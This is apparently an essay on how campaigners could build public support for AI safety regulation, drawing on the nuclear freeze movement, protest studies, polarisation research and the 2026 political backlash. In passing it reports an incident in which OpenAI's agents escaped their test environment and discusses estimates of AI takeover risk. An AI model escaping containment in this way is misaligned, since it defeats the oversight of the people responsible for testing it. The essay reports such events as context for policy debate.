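Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, thinks public pressure was a large part of why Reagan changed his position on nuclear weapons. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a nuclear freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a partisan threat that could affect the 1984 election. McFarlane led officials from several departments in a national speaking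 tour against it. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

Reagan's admirers give the credit to his military build-up or to Reagan himself. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," his successor, George H. W. Bush, said in 1992. But Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military strength had intimidated them. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* argues that Reagan had thought and written about nuclear weapons long before he held office, and that he pursued his own goals whether or not his advisers approved.

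*The Day After* is relevant to this dispute because Reagan watched it a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023) counts the film among the events of that autumn that reversed his policy. Overpeck finds no immediate change. Reagan still sent new missiles to Europe, and the film made him more eager for a defence system that could shoot missiles down, which was not what the activists wanted. If Craig is right, though, the president was the film's most important viewer, and a private screening might have had the same effect on policy without the 100 million other viewers.

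The timing and the officials' recollections are good evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said. The evidence that it produced the treaties is weaker, because Gorbachev took power in 1985, when Reagan had already won his last election and the movement was in decline. Wittner replies that Gorbachev took ideas from Western peace activists. That may be true, but a campaign can hardly plan on the other side choosing a sympathetic leader.

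The nuclear freeze movement rallied a million people in New York two and a half years after Forsberg's speech, but a major treaty took eight years. On the same schedule, a movement that started today would hold its mass rally in mid-2029 and see a treaty at the end of 2034. That would be soon enough on Erdil's timeline but much too late if AI takes over AI research in 2027.

### A danger without a Hiroshima

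Americans in 1983 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and three-quarters of those polled in 1981 expected a nuclear war within a few years. AI has caused no comparable disaster. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, when the OpenAI model escaped, and most people in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of it.

This makes AI campaigners' task harder, but it also gives them more people they could persuade. By 1983 nearly everyone already had an opinion about nuclear war, which may be why the film changed so few minds. Many voters have never heard a serious argument that AI could escape human control, and the Harvard talk had its largest effect on people new to the subject.

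The nuclear freeze was also easier to accept than an AI pause would be. Ordinary people didn't use nuclear weapons, so a freeze took nothing away from them, whereas more than a billion people use AI and would give up some of its benefits under a long pause. Governments owned the weapons and had been negotiating over them for decades. The American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, so both countries could stop without giving up a lead. The United States is ahead in AI, so a simple freeze would offer China much less.

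Forsberg's main insight might still apply. A slogan demanding that both countries stop together already addresses the objection about China, and the conservative men in Engagious's groups who worried about China mostly came to support a binding international agreement.

### Books, newsletters and the "do not accept" adverts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. But a book that sells 100,000 copies in the United States reaches fewer than one adult in 2,500, and many of its readers already agree with it. The book probably has more influence by giving journalists a reason to interview the authors, and by giving people like Soares an occasion to give talks like the one at Harvard.

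The subject has also begun to spread through channels outside AI. In September, *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (Craven, 2026), a newsletter for people who want to take political action, covered the danger of extinction from AI alongside election protection and a Senate race in Maine. Craven wrote that an article about a 10% chance of AI ending humanity within the decade "sent me into a spin." Readers of such a newsletter already call their representatives about other issues, so they may be easier to mobilise than people who have watched a documentary but never contacted a politician.

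In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares runs with others, launched an advertising campaign called "do not accept", with a cinema video and outdoor adverts in New York. Its message is that AI companies have signed the public up to a risk it never agreed to. The video warns that superintelligence threatens everything we love.

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objects that it never explains why. Viewers see that extinction would be terrible, which they already knew, and the advert then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two. It doesn't define superintelligence either, so some viewers may confuse it with the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence", which means all AI. Most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, rcc adds, so the leap to human extinction will seem far-fetched. As a comparison, rcc imagines an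 advert saying that scientists are trying to kill you and giving a web address for the details.

Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from *The Terminator*. Biddulph thought the field had many intellectual arguments for people who like them but too few emotional appeals for everyone else. Seth Herd, who wants campaigners to focus on the 2028 primaries, thought almost any advert was better than none, because people may take a lack of advertising as a sign that few people care.

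They are partly talking about different goals. Herd's reminder needs no argument and could work on someone who is already worried. For persuading everyone else, the chatbot experiments favour rcc's view, since the models that gave the most information changed the most minds. A cinema advert is too short for a nine-minute conversation, but it could include a sentence such as "Nobody knows how to control an AI that is smarter than us." MIRI could test the advert with and without that sentence on a few thousand randomly chosen people before paying for more screens.

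### Protest, and whether radicals help moderates

PauseAI held its largest protest so far in London in February 2026. About 300 people came, and the organisers called it a major step forward, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The New York rally for a nuclear freeze was over 3,000 times larger.

Larger protests seem to have more effect. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, studied the conservative Tea Party movement's rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places and not in others, which is close to random assignment. Where it stayed dry, more people attended, more voted Republican the following year, and members of Congress later voted more conservatively. But television coverage and wealthy donors also helped the Tea Party, and its members belonged mostly to one party, whose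 politicians feared losing primaries to them. An AI movement with supporters in both parties would not pose that threat.

A small movement may break the law to get attention. Members of StopAI, a more confrontational group than PauseAI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, attract publicity but reduce support for the movement. Omar Wasow estimated in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that violent protests in 1968 backfired, moving between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election. Wasow also found that peaceful protests tended to help the civil rights movement.

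Radicals may still help their more moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), with 2,772 people who read about fictional animal rights or climate groups. People liked a moderate group better if they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

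In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies didn't clearly increase. The study had no control group, so other news that week could explain some of the change.

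Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth and could tell it apart from the motorway protesters, but few voters could name an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. If activists vandalised a data centre, many people would probably associate the act with anyone who worries about AI, including the MPs who signed the letter to Burnham. Moderate AI groups would need to be much better known before they could expect to benefit from radicals.

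Protests can also lead people to quieter methods. In the discussion of *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*, one supporter said they had enjoyed PauseAI UK's protests and had also used ControlAI's tool to write to an MP. Several of their friends from outside the effective altruism movement had used the tool too.

### Wiblin's list for ordinary people

Wiblin, the podcast host who thinks a determined American government could stop the AI race, published a list of seven projects on 25 November for people who are worried about AI but can't change jobs. In Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, the argument is that large majorities already want slower, more careful development, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. Politicians fear public opinion, and they particularly fear blame for a disaster that people had warned them about. The first three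 projects need no special skills:

1. **Talk to friends, family and colleagues.** People judge which views are sensible partly by what those they trust believe. Wiblin suggests explaining how your own thinking has changed, and sending something informative to people who are starting to worry.
2. **Post about it on social media.** Wiblin says bot farms are producing huge numbers of posts against regulation, and that journalists and officials who spend a lot of time online may mistake these for public opinion. Ordinary people can correct that impression by repeatedly saying what they think.
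3. **Contact elected representatives.** Wiblin recommends writing, calling and visiting in person.

The third has the best experimental support. The first is plausible, since a friend can get someone's attention without paying for it. The case for posting is weaker. Nobody knows who runs the bots or whether they have influenced any official. If officials learn that bots are common, they may discount genuine posts too.

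Wiblin also thinks people outside the United States and China can make a difference, because a declaration of emergency by a medium-sized country might encourage others to act. Britain is a reasonable place to try, given the letter to Burnham, although its government has so far refused a much milder request.

One person's email has a tiny effect, so some campaigners would rather build organisations that produce thousands of them. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to do this across party lines. Its paid staff train volunteers to recruit and lead teams, especially in states that vote early in the presidential primaries. The group hopes that the next president will act on AI safety in early 2029. It says it can't yet tell whether volunteers will stay or run teams without help.

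Gates, who has since stepped down as director, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that such groups are badly short of money and need it within weeks. A founder would be expected to favour more funding for the field, but the urgency makes sense because the organisation needs two years to train its volunteers. Anyone who expects the decisive choices in 2027 should probably focus on their current representative instead, and ask for a meeting shortly before a vote on a particular AI bill.

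## Polarisation, badly aimed laws and honesty with voters

Outreach can harm the cause it promotes. A campaign might turn AI safety into one party's issue, which gives the other party a reason to block it. It might lead voters to demand laws that miss the main danger or stop useful technology. It might also provoke organised opponents, who persuade the public to distrust the people raising the alarm.

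### How climate change became a party issue

George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In the late 1990s roughly half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had already begun, according to Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008). By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. A bill to cap carbon emissions passed the House in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it. When Congress passed a large climate law in 2022, no Republican supported it, and a Republican Congress cut much of it back three years later.

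Fossil fuel companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula point to another cause of Republican scepticism in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). American news about the climate carried many statements from Democratic politicians, and Republicans tended to grow more sceptical after such coverage. If this explanation is right, a speech by a famous Democrat like Al Gore could increase Republicans' doubts even as it worried Democrats.

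### Where the parties stand on AI

Republican voters have not turned against AI safety in this way. Most of them told AP-NORC in September that AI is developing too fast, although the share was 22 points lower than among Democrats. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for government-designed safety tests. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage a week after the New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans two points ahead.

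Voters divide more when the question involves China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to slow AI development if America might fall behind China, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

Politicians are further apart than their voters. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described their positions in mid-September, a week after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made AI risk a national story. Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a summit with the heads of the AI companies. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Bernie Sanders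 wanted to ban superintelligence, Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

Several Republicans broke with their party. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said AI development must slow down so government could catch up. Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk, and John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Basu still thought consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029. Trump signed a voluntary accord two weeks later, but it needed no votes in Congress, so it doesn't refute Basu's view.

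The midterms probably made polarisation more likely, since Democrats in many races attacked Republicans over data centres and then won. That gives Democrats a reason to repeat the attack and Republicans a reason to dismiss the whole subject as a Democratic one. Polarisation would be damaging while Trump is president, because Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto. If they hold 56 Senate seats, they would need 11 Republicans there and dozens in the House. Barack Obama has been privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority, which may help to get a bill written. If he campaigned for this prominently in public, he could polarise the issue as Al Gore did with climate change.

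One committed party is arguably better than two indifferent ones when a problem is slow, because the committed party will eventually hold power. This argument is much weaker if the decisive choices come before January 2029.

### What bipartisan groups do about it

Groups that want to avoid a partisan split mostly pair people from each side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First. The Kill Switch Act, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Humans in Control also involve people from both sides. Testing scripts separately on conservatives and liberals, as Engagious did, should reveal any message that pleases one side but irritates the other.

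Climate campaigners tried pairing too. In 2016 two members of the House founded the Climate Solutions Caucus, which Republicans and Democrats could join only in pairs, one from each party. It grew to dozens of pairs. But Republicans gave up nothing by joining, and in 2018 most of those in the caucus voted for a resolution condemning a carbon tax, the policy many of the caucus's supporters most wanted.

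AI groups could avoid that result by asking legislators to sponsor a particular bill, and by getting Republicans to speak about it first. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, a speech by Hawley or Rogers does more to keep Republican voters' support than another by Sanders. AI campaigners also have an advantage because the industry's largest political network funds candidates in both parties, which makes opposition to regulation less tied to one party than the oil industry's opposition was. But it also means the industry can hold back both parties at once.

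### When voters demand the wrong law

Voters who want action on AI may not care much which law they get. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports a post-election poll in which AI came last among the issues that had driven people's votes, at 1%. Yet when the pollster asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to several campaigns, said that voters weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. A legislator could satisfy these voters with almost any law that hurts an AI company.

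A policy can give protesters what they asked for and still make people less safe, as Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations did. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, public opinion pushed the German government to close reactors early, and power companies burned more coal instead. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

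Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people who worry about AI are far too afraid of this sort of mistake. Grace, who is known for surveying AI researchers about their forecasts, makes three claims:

- Stopping dangerous AI soon matters much more than making sure that nobody stops AI too much. The stakes of over-regulation are tiny by comparison, and a clumsy law will often just slow things down by accident.
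- If the world stopped developing AI, it would probably start again. Grace compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again.
- Involving the public is not very dangerous. Grace rejects the picture of voters as a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be foolish to wake.

Her first claim depends on how large the risk is. A law might remove a tenth of the risk of AI takeover but delay the benefits of AI. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for people alive today, each year of delay leads to the deaths of about 0.75% of the world's people. The longest delay worth accepting, in years, is the reduction in risk, in percentage points, divided by 0.75.

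| Risk of takeover without the law | Reduction in risk | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.5 points | 6 years |
| 10% | 1 point | 16 months |
| 2% | 0.2 points | about 3 months |

Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 45% risk estimate can therefore tolerate a very clumsy law, but someone who puts the risk at 2% can do so only if they also count future generations, for whom a few years' delay hardly matters. On this calculation, a law that removes no risk, such as a ban on medical advice from chatbots, isn't worth any delay, whatever the starting risk.

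Counting future generations makes Grace's second claim more important, because a world that never built advanced AI might lose much of its potential. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an earlier response to this worry, put the chance of never building it at more than 1% but less than 10%, if AI isn't too hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades. It also quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accepted that humanity could be too cautious but thought it much more likely to be not cautious enough. Suppose that a stop has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and that a permanent stop would be as bad as a takeover. The stop is clearly worthwhile if it cuts the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points, as Plan A does on Greenblatt's later estimates, but it is a mistake if it cuts the risk by only one point.

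So Grace is right if the risk is high, but her argument won't convince people who think it's low. She also needs more support for her claim that the main effect of bad laws is to slow AI down. When the German reactors closed, something dirtier replaced them, and AI laws could have similar side effects. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. A law that discouraged companies from releasing models could have this effect if they kept training stronger ones for internal use. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) had warned that regulation could do more harm than the dangers it was meant to prevent, and preferred rules that make companies disclose what users need to know.

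Other critics object to regulation itself. The technology newsletter Stratechery, quoted in Reece (2026), would "rather roll the dice" than accept a national or global regime to regulate intelligence, on the grounds that living freely matters as well as surviving. Grace's comparison of too much regulation with too little leaves out this loss of freedom. The loss would be small under a testing requirement but large under a treaty that lets inspectors decide what anyone may compute.

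Some evidence supports her third claim. Only 21% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards. Voters who prefer standards seem willing to accept a sensible law if somebody proposes one, but they might also accept a useless law if nobody does.

### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within weeks the posts had 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI had gained more salience in a week than in the previous year. Opponents responded almost at once.

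Some of them accused AI-risk campaigners of running a coordinated influence operation. The most detailed version is Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. It alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Much of the evidence concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Wang documents the following:

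- Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.
- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. He was a director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation.
- Steven Adler, another of its leaders, gave money to a super PAC whose funds come mostly from Public First.
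- Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an AI bill later the same day. Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's.

These facts show that many of the people involved know each other, share funders and hold similar views, but not that anyone planned the events. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident themselves, and Bankman-Fried's foundation had collapsed before Hedley joined Longview. Rankings of campaign donors usually include gifts from a company's employees, which need not reflect a company strategy. Advocates draft legislation in advance so that it's ready when something happens, which can explain how quickly the two bills appeared, and Obernolte's was an amended version of an existing bill. Still, voters have a legitimate interest in these connections,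 so Wang's list of them is useful.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, makes the opposite accusation in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets with keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Posts of all nine kinds surged just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups linked to the AI industry, including Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The White House also shared a post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

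Johnston's evidence has similar limits. We would expect a surge after a huge news story whether or not the critics were coordinated. Johnston also searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so the data can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left. Proving coordination would require evidence of payments, shared instructions or drafts. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI risk too.

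The donations on both sides are easier to verify than the claims of plotting. Gage lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are also public. These donations give voters a reason to check an interested party's claims against someone else's, but they are not evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

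### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Another accusation is that warnings of extinction help the companies that issue them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that if OpenAI and Anthropic really think AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down. Accelerationists around Trump suspect the leading companies of seeking rules that would lock in their position. On the left, Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reports that some people thought even Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt, and takes this as a sign of deep distrust of the whole industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's picture of activists forcing the industry to slow down.

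Shulman's point that voluntary pauses favour the least cautious companies answers Sacks's challenge. The suspicion about self-serving rules is harder to dismiss, and campaigners can best address it by supporting rules that the leading companies dislike.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has trained the public to see AI as the creation of geniuses whom nobody else is qualified to question. He documents how journalists treated Coxon's claims, which were not new and came from a junior employee. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how civilisations end. But he says his real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities, and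 a framing that suits the industry can still describe a real danger. The public also now has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's authority, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, present personal guesses about its dangers as if they were measured frequencies, and make every present harm look trivial by multiplying those guesses by huge numbers of future people. They add that extinction is a convenient worry for companies because, unlike a lawsuit over discrimination, it doesn't threaten their profits now.

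The objection to multiplying by future people applies to strong longtermism, but not to Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which doesn't depend on counting them. The complaint that the numbers are guesses applies to both, and to most of the numbers in this debate. The claim about profits was more convincing when companies only had to fund some research. A bill that would pause advanced AI and imprison violators plainly threatens profits, and investors have spent heavily to stop much milder laws.

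Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that talk of extinction doesn't reduce public concern about AI's present harms, but AlgorithmWatch is more worried that it diverts money and officials' time from them. It cites $336 million from one foundation for AI safety research, and a fellowship, funded by the same foundation, that placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows influence, though it doesn't show what Heinrich would have done with a different adviser.

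### What honest persuasion requires

Campaigners can avoid manipulating voters, though they can't stop opponents from accusing them of it. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a useful test, which is whether someone considering a deception could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. A political campaign can apply this test by asking whether voters would feel cheated if they read its internal plans.

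A campaign that says AI will kill everyone by 2030 is dishonest if its own staff think there is a 10% chance. Coxon was more careful, writing that AI builders believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Admitting doubt seems to weaken a message only slightly. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020) that people trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a range, while vague verbal hedges reduced trust more. An honest leaflet could therefore say that some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and others around 2040, and that the country should prepare for the earlier date.

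Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) that an outside group's attack advert became less effective when people learned who had paid for it. This gives campaigns a reason to hide their donors, but it is also the best reason for voters to insist on knowing them, since the information evidently changes their judgement. The legal standard for disclosure is low, so a campaign that wants to be trusted should name its large donors in its adverts, especially if the law it supports would regulate one of them. It can also seek thousands of small donors, who are harder to portray as controlling the campaign.

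### A child-safety advert from someone who fears extinction

A campaigner who is deeply worried about AI takeover might run adverts only about chatbots that harm children, because such messages test better. If everything in the adverts is true and the campaigner also wants children to be safe, whether the campaign is honest depends mostly on the law it promotes.

If the law sets age limits and makes companies liable for harm to children, parents get what they were promised. The campaigner may privately hope the law will later lead to a regulator with broader powers, but people often join coalitions for different reasons, and voters don't expect a 30-second advert to list them. It would be enough for the campaign's website and spokespeople to mention the fear of existential risk and answer plainly when anyone asks about it.

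But if the law would also make companies test whether their models can escape human control, parents would be supporting costs and powers that the adverts never mentioned. Adding one sentence to the adverts would fix this: "The same law would test whether companies could lose control of their AI." The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that mentioning loss of control would do little to reduce support.

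The advert would be clearly dishonest if the campaigner used it to build support for a long halt to AI development. Families would give up possible medical treatments and cheaper services because of a danger nobody had told them about. They might agree that the danger justifies the sacrifice, but the campaign would have denied them the chance to decide.

Hiding the reason is also a poor gamble. Suppose that leaving extinction out gains a bill 4 points of support, but that exposure would lose it 30. With these invented numbers, secrecy loses support on average if the chance of exposure is above about 13%. The real chance is probably much higher. Wang found an account that Hedley had opened 11 years earlier, and the essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which recommends leading with present harms, is on a public forum that any journalist can read. Exposure would also damage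 other safety groups, including those that had always been open about their fears.

The AI groups' midterm adverts that never mentioned AI were much less open with voters than the child-safety advert. A voter couldn't have guessed from one that the sponsor cared about AI policy, let alone which policy it wanted. Campaigners who want voters to trust their warnings about AI should at least mention AI in their adverts.
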